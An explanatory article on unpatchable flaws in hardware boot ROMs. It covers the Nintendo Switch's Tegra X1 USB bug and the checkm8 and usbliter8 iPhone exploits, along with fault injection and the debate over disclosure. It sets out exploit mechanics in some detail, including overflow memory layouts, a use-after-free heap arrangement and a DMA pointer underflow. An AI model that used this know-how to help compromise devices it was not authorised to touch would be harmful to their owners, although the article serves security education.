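# Unpatchable hardware roots of trust in game consoles and phones

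## What is a hardware root of trust, and why can no update repair it?

A hardware root of trust is the code and keys, fixed in a chip at the factory, that a device trusts without checking them. Game consoles, phones and many other computers use one to decide which software may run. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *roots of trust* as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." Every later security check on the device depends on it. If it contains a mistake, the vendor can fix it in new chips but not in those already sold, because no software update can change that part of the silicon. Researchers have found such mistakes in the first Nintendo Switch and in several generations of iPhone.

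### From power-on to the first app

A processor that has just received power has no operating system loaded, so it first runs the boot ROM, a program in read-only memory. On an iPhone, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the boot ROM (which Apple also calls SecureROM) contains an Apple public key and uses it to check the next program, a bootloader named iBoot. If the check succeeds, iBoot runs and checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. Once the kernel is running, the operating system checks each app before opening it. Phones with an A9 or older chip have one more small loader between the boot ROM and iBoot. This sequence, in which each stage checks the next before running it, is called the chain of trust.

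Only the first stage of the boot chain cannot be changed. The Tegra X2, a chip that Nvidia makes for cars and other embedded systems, loads its second boot stage from ordinary storage. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) note in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* that Nvidia advertises the ability to replace this second stage after the chips have left the factory. A bug in that stage, in iBoot or in a kernel is fairly routine to fix. The vendor corrects the code, signs the new version and sends it out, and the stage before it checks the new version and runs it.

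Secure boot follows the logic of a proof by induction. *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, by Arbaugh, Farber and Smith, explained in the 1990s that a layer is sound if the layers below it are sound and control passes upward only after a check has succeeded. The base case is an assumption that the hardware at the bottom is valid, because no earlier stage can check it. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST draft (Regenscheid, 2017), states that a root of trust has to behave correctly "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

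A device may contain more than one such chain, which matters when the main one breaks. For example, the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that guards passcode checks and data keys, checks its own software when it starts.

### Signatures, keys and fuses

The checks combine a hash function with a digital signature. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, called a hash, that is often 256 bits long. Changing one byte of a bootloader changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. A digital signature ties the hash to a particular signer. The vendor uses a private key, the signing key, to compute a signature for each program it releases, and keeps that key off the devices. Each device holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them.

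In RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is a number d. To sign a program with hash h, the vendor computes s = h^d mod n. (Real systems first pad h into a fixed format.) The device computes s^e mod n and compares the result with its own hash of the program it has just loaded. The vendor chooses e and d so that the device's operation reverses the vendor's, and finding d from the public key is as hard as factoring n.

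A public key doesn't need to be secret, but it must be impossible to replace. AMD's *Using Authentication* (2026), a guide for engineers who build products on the company's chips, describes a common arrangement. The chip permanently stores only a hash of the public key, and the key arrives with the software. The device hashes the key it receives and uses it only if the result matches the stored hash. AMD also uses two key pairs, with the primary key signing the secondary public key and the secondary key signing the software.

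Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Vendors use it to keep boot code secret from competitors and hackers. The chip has to decrypt that code on its own, so the key must be stored inside the chip, where it is called a ROM key. NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning* describes an array of 64 ROM keys, each 256 bits long, in the internal ROM of its Jetson computers. Devices on the same platform share these keys, so anyone who extracts them from one device has them for all the others.

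Manufacturers store keys and settings that differ between products in fuses. NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning* explains that a fuse bit cannot return to 0 once it has been set to 1. Fuses can hold the hash of a vendor's public key, or a flag that marks a chip as a finished product and disables its factory test functions.

### Why the vendor locks itself out

If a vendor made the first stage rewritable, malware that reached the deepest level of the system could rewrite it too, unless something checked each rewrite first. That checker would need its own code and key, and the device would have to trust it without checking it. If the checker were also rewritable, it would need the same protection, so the chain of checks can end only at code that cannot change.

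Regenscheid notes that vendors protect roots of trust either by making them immutable or by verifying any change before applying it. An updatable root checks its own replacement, which allows repairs, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the check can install a permanent replacement that blocks the vendor's later updates.

Neither an attacker nor the vendor can change code in read-only memory, because the code is part of the circuit and no command exists that writes to it, whoever holds the keys. Some designs allow small corrections. Tegra chips can apply them to the boot ROM from fuses, but Temkin (2018) found in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, the report on the Switch bug, that a production setting had disabled this on devices customers already had. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion of the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about security flaws, examined checkm8, a 2019 exploit for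 the boot ROMs of the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X. The only sure remedy they could name was switching to a device with a different chip.

### A USB port open before any defence

If the boot ROM did nothing but load one file and check one signature, it might be small enough to get right. It has another job. When a device's storage is blank or corrupt there is no bootloader to run, and the boot ROM is the only code left that can bring the device back. So it contains a recovery mode, which accepts software over USB. Bootlin's *Recovery boot on Rockchip SoCs*, by an embedded-Linux engineering firm, gives the typical uses: reviving a "bricked" device, and loading software onto new ones during manufacturing. Nvidia's factory tool for burning fuses sends its program to the chip in just this way. Nvidia's name for the mode is RCM and Apple's is DFU. (Apple reserves the words "Recovery mode" for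 a similar mode that belongs to iBoot.)

On a finished product, recovery mode accepts only signed software. But the boot ROM has to receive a message over USB before it can check the signature. To do this, it answers the host computer's requests about what sort of device it is, reads length fields and copies data into buffers. All of these steps handle unsigned data from whoever controls the host. Temkin reconstructed the boot ROM code of the Tegra X1, the chip in the first Switch, and found that it reads in a full command and its payload before checking the signature. The bug that compromised the Switch's security was in the USB handling.

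Modern operating systems have several defenses against a mistake of that kind. They place programs at unpredictable addresses and mark memory that holds data as not executable. They also put guard values on the stack, the area of memory that records where each function should return, to detect overwrites. Temkin found none of these defenses in the Tegra boot ROM, and presumed that Nvidia had left out the guard values to limit complexity and save scarce memory.

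A boot ROM normally finishes by hiding its own code and cutting off access to secrets in the chip. An attacker who takes over during recovery mode gains control while those secrets are still accessible. Temkin reported that on the Tegra X1, the attacker's program could read the keys in the fuses.

### Four kinds of break

Among hackers, a "jailbreak" is the removal of a vendor's limits on what a console or phone can run. In AI, the word has an unrelated meaning, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The terms "device jailbreak" and "model jailbreak" distinguish the two.

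Many device jailbreaks exploit flaws in the operating system, which the vendor then patches. Breaks at the root of trust come in four kinds, which differ in what the attacker gains, how widely one success applies, and how long the break lasts. A tethered break disappears at reboot, so someone has to repeat it from a connected device, while a persistent break survives.

| Kind of break | What the attacker gains | Physical access | Does one success serve for all units? |
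|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in boot ROM code | Control of the device from its first moments, often including its secrets | At every boot, if the bug is in USB recovery mode | Yes, for every unit with the same boot ROM |
| ROM key read out of the chip | Readable boot code, in which to look for bugs | Once, to one unit | Yes, if units share the key |
| Signing key recovered by outsiders | The power to sign software that devices accept as the vendor's own | None beyond what installing software takes | Yes, for every unit that trusts the key |
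| Fault injection against correct code | A skipped or wrong instruction, often enough to run unsigned code | At every boot, or once to fit an implant | No, though secrets read from one unit may serve for all |

A bug in boot ROM code is an ordinary programming mistake, but nobody can correct it because the ROM cannot be rewritten. Chips of one design contain the same code, so an exploit that works on one unit works on the rest. The attacker cannot change the ROM either. After a reboot, the original code runs and checks the next stage again, so these exploits are usually tethered, meaning they must be run again after each restart. Hatleback and colleagues write that an attacker using checkm8 must have the phone in hand, put it into DFU mode and plug it into a computer, and that a restart undoes the changes. Without the owner's passcode or fingerprint, the attacker still cannot get at what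 the Secure Enclave protects.

In June 2026 the research group Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, a similar exploit that runs code in the boot ROMs of Apple's A12 and A13 chips. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026), it takes less than two seconds but requires the phone to be in DFU mode and connected to a special microcontroller board.

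Having a device's ROM key does not by itself let someone run their own code on it. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* covered an alleged leak of keys that Sony cannot change in consoles already sold. Anyone with valid keys could decrypt the bootloader and study it for weaknesses, but a jailbreak would still have to get past Sony's other defences. Being able to read boot code is normally not enough to make a device accept an altered version, which also needs a valid signature. The exception is a chip that uses a symmetric key for authentication as well as for secrecy, because anyone who extracts the authentication key can also forge messages that the chip will accept. Tegra's recovery mode, for example, can check commands with AES-CMAC, a symmetric method, instead of RSA.

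The signing key is far more useful to an attacker. It never enters the device, so outsiders can't read it out of a chip. They have to steal it or, as happened with the PlayStation 3, work it out from the vendor's signatures. They can then sign any software they like, and it will pass the device's checks at every boot, without a special cable or an opened case. Regenscheid warns that a thief could use such a key to damage devices or plant malware, and says that any signature system needs a way to recover from a compromised key, such as a hierarchy of keys or an update to the stored public keys. Neither helps much if the public half of the compromised key is stored in ROM or fuses.

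Fault injection can work even when the program has no mistakes. The attacker briefly disturbs the chip's supply voltage, clock or some other physical condition so that the chip skips or miscomputes an instruction. Lu (2019), in *Injecting Software Vulnerabilities with Voltage Glitching*, did this to the PlayStation Vita, a handheld console. The Vita's boot ROM correctly checked the size of the bootloader before reading it in. Lu guessed that the check protected a fixed-size buffer and dropped the voltage during the check, causing a buffer overflow. The search for the right timing ran overnight. After that, the same settings worked more than 80% of the time, provided nobody moved or touched the equipment.

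Much lower success rates can still be enough, because an attacker who can reset the device can try again. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes how the security firm NCC Group used a glitch to bypass a signature check on a MediaTek chip in roughly 15 to 23% of attempts.

Bittner and colleagues found a loader in the Tegra X2's boot ROM that Nvidia keeps for its own testing. A fuse check blocks access to it on finished products, and the loader does not require signed code. The team bypassed the fuse check with a voltage glitch, in most cases within two seconds once they had found the timing. They then read out the whole boot ROM and its keys, and decrypted the second boot stage. The attack needs a new glitch at every boot, which a small circuit inside the device can produce automatically. The hacking group Team Xecuter had already built such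 an implant for the Switch.

Such work on a single unit can lead to an attack that works on a whole product line. The Tegra X1's boot ROM blocks access to its own code just before it hands over control. Several groups used voltage glitches to skip the instruction that sets the block. According to Bittner and colleagues, the extracted code revealed a software bug that could be exploited on other units without glitching.

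## How did one USB request break the first Nintendo Switches?

The software bug that hackers found in the Tegra X1's extracted boot ROM is catalogued as CVE-2018-6242. In April 2018, two groups published exploits for it. ReSwitched, the Switch hacking project in which Temkin took part, named its exploit Fusée Gelée, French for "frozen rocket", and fail0verflow named its own ShofEL2. Both exploits run an attacker's program on a Switch before any of Nintendo's code starts. By then, Nintendo had shipped more than 14.8 million Switches, all apparently vulnerable, according to Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable*.

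### A reply with no upper limit

When someone plugs in a USB device, the host computer sends it short standard queries called control requests. Each one includes a 16-bit field giving the longest reply the host will accept, so the host can ask for up to 65,535 bytes. Under the USB standard, the device sends the number of bytes requested or the number it has available, whichever is less.

One USB control request asks for a two-byte status value. The host can request the status of the whole device or of an endpoint, one of the separate channels that share the USB connection. Before replying, the boot ROM limits the reply to the smaller of two numbers, the length available and the length the host requested. Temkin found that the code sets the available length to 2 for the whole device, but to the requested length for an endpoint. The two numbers are then always equal, so the host can request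 more than two bytes and the check won't shorten the reply.

That comparison comes too late to prevent the damage, because the boot ROM has already copied the reply into the buffer from which the USB hardware will send it. It copies as many bytes as the request specifies, so asking for an endpoint's status with a length of 65,535 makes it copy the two status bytes and the 65,533 bytes that follow them in memory. Temkin found the same mistake in the replies to two other standard requests, one about the device's configuration and one about its interfaces.

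The boot ROM copies those bytes into a buffer far too small to hold them, so it overwrites the memory beyond it. If the code had sent the bytes directly from their original location, the bug would only have leaked memory contents to the host.

The bug was easy to notice. When Temkin sent an oversized status request to an older Tegra chip, the T124, it returned far more than the expected two bytes, so anyone who tried an unusual length could have seen that something was wrong. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* describes the bug as "so obvious that multiple people have independently discovered it".

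### From the buffer to the stack

An overflow is useful to an attacker only if something important lies in its path. Temkin worked out how the Tegra X1 uses its memory during recovery mode. (The addresses are in hexadecimal, or base 16.)

| Address | What is there | Distance to the top of the stack |
|---|---|---|
| 0x40005000 | Lower USB buffer | 45,056 bytes |
| 0x40009000 | Upper USB buffer | 28,672 bytes |
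| Just below 0x40010000 | The stack, which grows downward from that address | – |
| 0x40010000 and up | The payload, meaning the program that the host sends, up to 196,608 bytes | – |

The upper buffer starts 0x7000 (28,672) bytes below the top of the stack. Copying 65,535 bytes into it overwrites the entire stack and continues 36,863 bytes past the top. The same copy into the lower buffer ends 20,479 bytes past the top.

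Because the stack holds the functions' return addresses, someone who can overwrite it with chosen values can send the processor anywhere in memory.

The chosen values come from the payload. The copy starts at the two status bytes, which are on the stack, and reads upward. It soon passes 0x40010000 and enters the area where the boot ROM stores the payload. By the time it has filled the 28,672 bytes between the upper buffer and the top of the stack, it is writing data that the host has just sent.

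The boot ROM does not run a signature check on any of that data until the whole message, a 680-byte command and the payload, has arrived. Until then it checks only that the stated length is plausible. It also writes the payload directly to the address where an approved program would run. While it waits for the rest of the message, it must keep answering control requests, including the faulty one. If the overflow happens during this wait, the processor jumps into the payload and never reaches the signature check, even though nothing was wrong with the RSA arithmetic or Nintendo's keys.

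The boot ROM lacked three defenses that would each have hindered the attack. A guard value would have revealed the overflow by changing along with the return addresses, memory protection would have prevented the payload from running, and randomized addresses would have forced the attacker to guess which return address to write.

### Why software could not shield this bug

The Tegra X1's boot ROM had other serious bugs. Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, a page on a wiki about the console's internals, describes one in the code that wakes the chip from deep sleep. Before sleeping, the system saves its memory settings in registers. When the chip wakes, the boot ROM reads these settings back and, without checking them, writes values to addresses they specify. Anyone who can change the registers can take over the boot ROM.

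Nintendo could not correct that code either, but it could make the registers harder to reach. The first version of the Switch's system software let ordinary programs access them, and version 2.0.0 restricted access to the console's most privileged software. Hackers found ways around the restriction, but Nintendo could respond each time with a normal update, and it closed one of these routes as late as version 8.0.0.

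No such response was possible for the USB bug, because an attacker can reach it through the boot ROM itself at power-on, before the chip has loaded anything that Nintendo can update. This makes it much worse than a boot ROM flaw that can be reached only through updatable software.

### What the attacker's program controlled

A small processor, which Nvidia calls the Boot and Power Management Processor, runs the boot ROM and later starts the main processors. Temkin's exploit takes over this processor before the "lock-outs" hide the boot ROM's code and the keys in the fuses, so the attacker's program can read both. It can also start the main processors with its own code. That code runs at the highest privilege level, normally reserved for the secure monitor, a small program with authority over the operating system.

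fail0verflow used this access to run Linux. Its exploit places a loader of about 2.5 kilobytes in the chip's memory, and the loader fetches everything else over the USB cable. The group built the rest from the startup software of Google's Pixel C, a tablet with the same Nvidia chip. Only one component was closed-source, an optional routine that tunes the main memory. (Without it the memory runs at about 200 MHz, which fail0verflow says "cripples performance".) Every program that ran after the boot ROM was one that the hackers had chosen.

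The exploit is tethered and changes nothing in the console's built-in storage. fail0verflow pointed out that this made it undetectable to the console's software at the time, as long as the user also left that storage alone. An owner could run Linux from a memory card and later go back to Nintendo's system.

A persistent version would have needed a way past the signature checks at a normal startup, and knowing the console's secret keys did not provide one. The closest anyone came was an attack described on Switchbrew. The Switch's first bootloader decrypts the next program with a key that it reads from storage, without properly checking that the key is correct. Someone who has extracted the console's secret boot key can replace the stored key, which makes the next program decrypt to random bytes. An attacker could keep trying keys until those bytes passed a few simple checks and ran usefully.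 Switchbrew estimates that this would take 2^80 attempts or more. At a billion attempts per second, 2^80 attempts would take about 38 million years. Nintendo removed this possibility in its 6.2.0 update.

### Getting into recovery mode

According to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an attacker needs physical access to the device's USB port and a way to force the device to restart in recovery mode.

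Tegra chips enter recovery mode when they find no valid bootloader in storage, when certain signals are present at power-on, or when software has set a particular bit before a restart. On many devices, a combination of buttons produces the signals. The Switch has no physical button for one of them, which the Tegra design calls Home. fail0verflow found that this signal leads to a contact in the rail for the right-hand controller. Owners could bridge the contact with a piece of wire or a small 3D-printed part, without opening the case.

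The software route could in principle have spared the owner even that, but it requires already having deep control of the running system. Nobody could use the bug over the internet against a Switch that was just turned on and connected.

Because the attack requires recovery mode, some vendors could protect devices they had already sold by disabling it. Cisco, which used the Tegra X1 in its WebEx video-conferencing systems, released an update in June 2018 that permanently disables recovery mode on them (Cisco, 2018). Reinstalling older software does not restore the mode, which suggests that the update makes an irreversible change to the hardware, such as burning a fuse. The faulty code is still in the chip, but an attacker can no longer reach it. Presumably, nobody can use recovery mode to revive a unit whose storage becomes corrupted, either.

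Another vendor, Toradex, makes small computer modules for industrial products. It wrote in *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) that the bug mattered only to customers who used secure boot, and it planned no action. A device that already runs unsigned software has no signature check to bypass.

### Many finders and one leak

Switchbrew credits fail0verflow and a hacker called shuffle2 with finding the bug first, in January 2018. It also names four other people or teams that found it independently, including Temkin with ReSwitched, and adds "many others". Some hackers may have had it earlier. Packet Storm reported that hackers seemed to have used an exploit of this kind in September 2017 to unlock a copy of the game *NES Golf* hidden on every Switch. On the day the bug became public, the Switch hacker smealum wrote that "seemingly everyone had everything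 for months".

In early January 2018 one of the groups, Team Xecuter, which sold console-hacking products, announced a hack it planned to sell that would work on any Switch regardless of its system software. MyBroadband's *Nintendo Switch hack unveiled* (2018) reported that the group had posted a decryption key for part of the console's bootloader as proof, and expected to release the product between March and May. The key proved that Team Xecuter had gained deep access to the console, but not that it had used the same bug.

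fail0verflow made its own announcement later that month. In a tweet of January 16, quoted in International Business Times' *Nintendo Switch Hack Works On All Consoles Without Modchip, Release Date Unknown* (2018), it wrote that its exploit was a boot ROM bug that Nintendo could not patch in existing consoles. The group then reported the bug to Google, because many Android devices use Tegra chips, and set a deadline of 90 days. The deadline was April 25, so the clock must have started around January 25.

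Temkin reported the bug to Nvidia and also alerted Nintendo. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in NVIDIA Tegra Chipsets Allows for Code Execution* reports that she had not accepted a reward. She agreed with Nvidia to publish her findings on June 15 or when another group made the bug public, whichever came first.

On April 23, someone published the bug anonymously, two days before fail0verflow's deadline and 53 days before the date in Temkin's agreement. Temkin released her report and a working exploit the same day. fail0verflow at first said it would wait, then published ShofEL2 as well. Nintendo told TechCrunch that it had nothing to announce. Nvidia acknowledged the problem in a security notice that also covered other affected products, including its Shield tablet and the Pixel C.

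### Should anyone publish a bug that nobody can fix?

Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the vendor first and publish after an agreed delay, so that the vendor can distribute a patch before attackers learn of the flaw. The boot ROMs of Switches already in people's homes could not be patched, but the delay gave Nvidia time to warn the companies that used its chips. Those companies could then look for workarounds like Cisco's or correct the units they had yet to build. Temkin thought that Nvidia had been given enough time for this. Corrected Switches were reportedly on sale by July, according to *Nintendo reportedly rolling out new more hack proof Switch hardware* (2018).

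Temkin argued for publishing promptly because several groups already appeared to have the exploit and one intended to sell it, so silence would have left only the public uninformed. Owners who knew about the bug could judge their own risk and, where possible, move to other devices. She also objected to Team Xecuter's endorsement of piracy and its plan to profit from keeping the information to a few people.

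The leak strengthened this argument. Temkin told The Register (*I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*, 2018) that the timing of disclosure changes once someone has shared an unpatchable exploit, even in an underground forum. Malicious actors can then build on the fragments, and at that point she preferred the public to have the full details.

The main argument against publishing was piracy, and fail0verflow had hesitated because its members had seen what happened with earlier consoles. They released ShofEL2 partly because they expected the bug to come out anyway, possibly through "a certain piracy modchip team". The worry about piracy proved justified. Team Xecuter shipped SX Pro, which let owners play pirated games on the latest system software, on June 15, according to NintendoSoup's *Nintendo’s Piracy Nightmare Is About To Happen On Switch* (2018). The group's SX OS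 software cost $25, Gizmodo reported. Nintendo's *Circumvention Devices* describes the usual product as a "USB piracy stick" that works with such software. In a later US prosecution, covered by TorrentFreak, a plea agreement described how one defendant had marketed these products, of which SX OS was among the most lucrative.

It's much less clear that publication caused the piracy. Team Xecuter had announced its product more than three months before the leak, with evidence that it could already read protected parts of the system. But SX Pro missed the March-to-May window and shipped more than seven weeks after two working exploits had become public. The published code may or may not have helped Team Xecuter finish. With that code available, owners no longer had to rely on a commercial seller. This had some value because, according to Gizmodo, Team Xecuter had put code in SX OS that could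 disable a console, to stop people from copying the software.

Temkin's argument about informing users also fits some devices better than others. On a Switch, the person using the exploit is normally the owner, who wants to run Linux, back up saved games or play pirated games. Nintendo and the game publishers bear the loss, and telling owners about the bug doesn't protect those companies. But a stranger with a few minutes alone with a Pixel C or a meeting-room video system could plant software on it, so owners of such devices had good reason to want to know about the bug early.

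They also had the most to lose from early publication. Cisco issued its advisory on June 20, 58 days after working exploits appeared, and knew of no malicious use by then. That is weak evidence that none had occurred, since an attack that leaves no trace in storage is hard to notice, but it is consistent with a bug that nobody could exploit remotely.

Publication also made it possible to repair another device, though this benefit played little part in the dispute at the time. Nvidia's SHIELD TV, a media player from 2015, contains the same chip, and its recovery mode accepts only programs signed with a key that Nvidia holds. If the software became corrupted, the owner had no official way to repair the device at home. Lu (2022), in *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*, describes using ReSwitched's published tool to get past the signature check and revive a dead unit.

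## How were iPhone boot ROMs broken, and what stayed protected?

Like the Tegra X1's, Apple's boot ROMs failed in the USB handling that runs in recovery mode before any signature check. Hackers have published two exploits covering nine generations of iPhone chips: checkm8 in 2019, for the A5 to the A11, and usbliter8 in 2026, for the A12 and A13. The stakes differ from those on a Switch because a phone holds its owner's messages, photos and passwords, and the attacker is often a thief or a police examiner. Both exploits take over the main processor, but neither by itself controls the Secure Enclave, whose keys, together with a passcode, protect much of that data.

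### checkm8: a pointer to memory already given back

A program that needs memory for a short time takes a block from a shared pool, called the heap, and returns, or frees, the block when finished. It keeps the block's address in a variable called a pointer, and freeing the block doesn't erase the pointer. If the program later writes through the old pointer, it may overwrite whatever now occupies that memory. Programmers call this mistake a use-after-free. Attackers can exploit it if they control what the program writes and can get something important placed in the freed block.

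The bug behind checkm8, catalogued as CVE-2019-8900, is a use-after-free in DFU mode. According to a technical analysis on Habr, a Russian site for programmers, the boot ROM sets aside a buffer when DFU mode starts, to hold the software that a connected computer will send. The computer first sends a short packet containing the length of the transfer. If the buffer is large enough, the boot ROM records the buffer's address and the expected length in global variables. It then writes the incoming data to that address and clears the variables when the transfer is complete.

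An attacker can announce a transfer, skip the data and make DFU mode end. The boot ROM then frees the buffer but doesn't clear the variables, because the transfer never finished. It has received no valid software, so it starts DFU mode again with the old address still stored. The next data the computer sends can go to memory the boot ROM has already freed.

The stale pointer is harmless by itself because the boot ROM allocates the same blocks in the same order every time it enters DFU mode, so the new buffer has the same address as the old one. The attacker has to make the second round use the heap differently, which is possible because of another bug. If the USB connection resets at the right moment, the boot ROM never frees certain small queued replies. These change which gaps in the heap are available, so the boot ROM puts its new buffer somewhere else, and records of pending USB requests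 now occupy the old buffer's place.

Each of those records contains the address of a function to run when the request finishes. The attacker uses the stale pointer to overwrite that address, so the processor runs the attacker's code instead. On the Switch, a single oversized request was enough to overwrite the return addresses. The checkm8 exploit needs two bugs and a carefully arranged heap, but it also runs the attacker's code without forging Apple's signature.

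### How a fix in iBoot gave the bug away

The hacker axi0mX found the bug in the summer of 2018 while comparing versions of iBoot, the bootloader that Apple can update. This technique, called patch diffing, shows where a bug was by revealing what the vendor changed to fix it. Attackers can usually exploit a bug found this way only until owners install the update. But Apple's boot ROM is roughly a small version of iBoot, and the two share most of their code, including the USB code. A change to iBoot in a test version of iOS 12 therefore revealed a mistake that was also in the boot ROM of every iPhone then on sale, where Apple couldn't correct it.

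Sharing code between the boot ROM and updatable software saves work, and it means the boot ROM contains code that Apple has tested elsewhere. But when a vendor fixes a bug in the updatable copy, attackers can learn from the fix where to look in the permanent one.

axi0mX published the exploit on September 27, 2019. On the same day another hacker, littlelailo, reported having found the same bug in March, and released a description of it. As with the Switch, people working separately had reached the same flaw. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), an analysis that the security firm released that day, called it the first public boot ROM exploit for an iPhone since 2010. The A12 and A13 no longer had the bug, but Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which did.

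An attacker who uses checkm8 can start unsigned software and switch on the chip's hardware debugging functions. The exploit also gives access to the circuit that decrypts Apple's boot software with a key shared by all chips of the same model. Software can use this circuit to decrypt data but can't read the key. Apple's design was better in this respect than Nvidia's Tegra X1, where an attacker's program could read the secret keys.

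### usbliter8: twelve bytes at a time

usbliter8 exploits a bug in the circuitry of a USB controller in Apple's chips, designed by Synopsys. The controller uses direct memory access (DMA), which means it writes incoming packets to memory without involving the processor. It keeps a pointer to where it will write next.

Every USB request begins with a setup packet, which should be exactly 8 bytes long. According to Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026), the controller stores up to three of these packets in a row, which takes 24 bytes. When a fourth arrives, the controller subtracts 24 from the pointer to return to the start of the buffer and writes the new packet there.

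The subtraction is correct only if the three packets really moved the pointer forward by 24 bytes. The controller also accepts packets that are too short, and these can move it forward by only 4 bytes each. It still subtracts 24. If the pointer starts a cycle at address p, it ends at

p + (3 × 4) − 24 = p − 12.

| Position of the pointer, in bytes from the start of the buffer | Full packets | Short packets |
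|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After three packets | 24 | 12 |
| After the controller subtracts 24 | 0 | −12 |
| After ten such cycles | 0 | −120 |

Each cycle writes 12 bytes and then starts again 12 bytes lower, so the attacker can work backward through memory without leaving gaps.

An ordinary computer can't send such packets because its USB hardware only produces correct ones, so the exploit runs on a small microcontroller board. Elcomsoft sells phone-extraction software to investigators, and its *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) explains that even the board's built-in USB controller isn't flexible enough, so the exploit itself produces the signals on the wires.

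### Why the A11 and the A14 escape

On the A11, the boot ROM's USB driver sets the pointer back to its original value after every packet, so the errors don't accumulate. The A12's driver doesn't reset the pointer, so the A12, which closed the hole behind checkm8, was also the first chip exposed to usbliter8.

The A14 and later chips are protected for another reason. Apple's chips have a unit called a DART, which controls which memory a component such as the USB controller can reach. The boot ROMs of the A12 and A13 leave the USB controller's DART in bypass mode, so the controller can write anywhere in the memory that the boot ROM is using. Paradigm Shift found that later boot ROMs appear to configure the DART correctly. The controller may still miscalculate its pointer on these chips, but the DART stops it from writing to the memory that the attacker needs, whether or not the designers knew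 about the bug.

### What pointer authentication cost the attackers

Taking control of an A12 is fairly simple once the pointer can move backward. The USB code's stack lies just below the buffer, so the attacker soon reaches a saved return address and replaces it.

The A13's boot ROM uses pointer authentication to defend against this. When the processor saves a return address on the stack, it adds a short code computed from the address and a secret key. It checks the code before using the address, and an attacker who doesn't know the key can't produce a valid code for a different address.

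Paradigm Shift had to find an address that pointer authentication did not protect, while keeping the boot ROM running. The team first corrupted some of the DART's records, which also lie near the buffer. When DFU mode ended, the boot ROM's cleanup code used these records and made a few small writes where the team wanted them. One write kept a damaged heap block away from a check that would have detected the damage. Another made the chip hang after an error instead of restarting. The team also had to time its writes so that the processor would restore some values the attack had overwritten. *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* (Paganini, 2026) describes the last step, replacing the address of the routine that handles USB signals. Pointer authentication appeared to cover only return addresses on the stack, so nothing checked this one.

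Pointer authentication made the exploit much harder to write, and a less skilled team might have given up. But Paradigm Shift had to do this work only once. The finished program runs in about a second, and its users don't need to understand how it gets past the defense.

Paganini reports that Paradigm Shift coordinated the disclosure with Apple, and that Apple had issued no security advisory by June 19, the day after publication. Chawake (2026) reports in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* that in July a judge ordered the exploit taken offline in a lawsuit that accuses a researcher of stealing trade secrets. Elcomsoft had already published its own modified version almost two weeks before Chawake's report, and that version adds functions for reading and writing memory.

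### Does either exploit survive a restart?

Sources conflict on whether changes made with usbliter8 survive a restart. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026) reported that "altered firmware survives reboots". In its own instructions for the exploit, copied on codekk's *usbliter8* page, Paradigm Shift calls it "tethered", meaning that a restart undoes it.

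Paradigm Shift is almost certainly right that the exploit does not survive a restart. The exploit changes what is in working memory, which the chip loses when it restarts, and the boot ROM would then reject an altered iBoot in the phone's storage. The flaw itself is permanent, which may explain the confusion about whether the exploit is too. Hatleback and colleagues found that checkm8 does not survive a restart either.

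Someone with full control of a phone can still leave traces in its storage. For example, checkra1n, a jailbreak based on checkm8, changes the phone's contents, but it has to run again after each restart.

Both exploits also need physical access to the phone. Mascellino (2026), in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, sees the main risk in seized, stolen or unattended devices. An attacker could start altered software on an unattended phone and put the phone back, and that software could record the passcode when the owner next typed it. Trail of Bits warned that no one can detect the use of checkm8 itself, only side effects of what the attacker did with it. An owner who suspects tampering can force a restart before entering the passcode, which should remove anything that depends on the exploit.

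### What the Secure Enclave protects

Before the Secure Enclave, a boot ROM exploit gave much more access to an owner's data. In 2013 Trail of Bits used the 2010 boot ROM exploit to try passcodes on an iPhone until one worked. Code running on the main processor could make unlimited guesses. The iPhone 5s, released later that year, was the first to have a Secure Enclave.

The Enclave shares a chip with the main processor but has its own boot ROM, encrypted memory and encryption circuit. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a random key, the UID, that the factory burns into each chip's fuses. No software can read this key, and even the Enclave's own operating system, sepOS, can use it only through the circuit. The keys to the owner's files depend on both the UID and the passcode. Copying the phone's storage to a faster computer therefore doesn't help an attacker, because that computer lacks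 the UID. The attacker has to guess the passcode on the phone, through the Enclave, which imposes delays and limits the number of attempts.

An iPhone set to erase itself allows 10 attempts. Against a randomly chosen six-digit passcode, 10 guesses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. (People don't choose randomly, so the real odds are better for the attacker.)

Apple expected someone to break the main boot ROM again. In a 2016 presentation cited by Trail of Bits, it listed such an exploit among the threats it had designed the Enclave to withstand. If an attacker turns on the main processor's debugging functions, as checkm8 can do, the Enclave changes its UID key, and the phone can never again decrypt the data already on it.

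Apple added further protections over time:

- From the A10, the Enclave denies access to passcode-protected data when the phone has started from DFU mode. Certain keys also depend on a hash of the sepOS version that is running, so altered software would get different keys.
- From the A12, a separate storage chip helps to guard the passcode. A newer version, in devices that Apple first released in fall 2020 or later, counts the attempts itself. It adds one to the counter before it checks a guess, so an attacker gains nothing by cutting the power after a wrong one. After too many attempts it erases the data needed to unlock the device.
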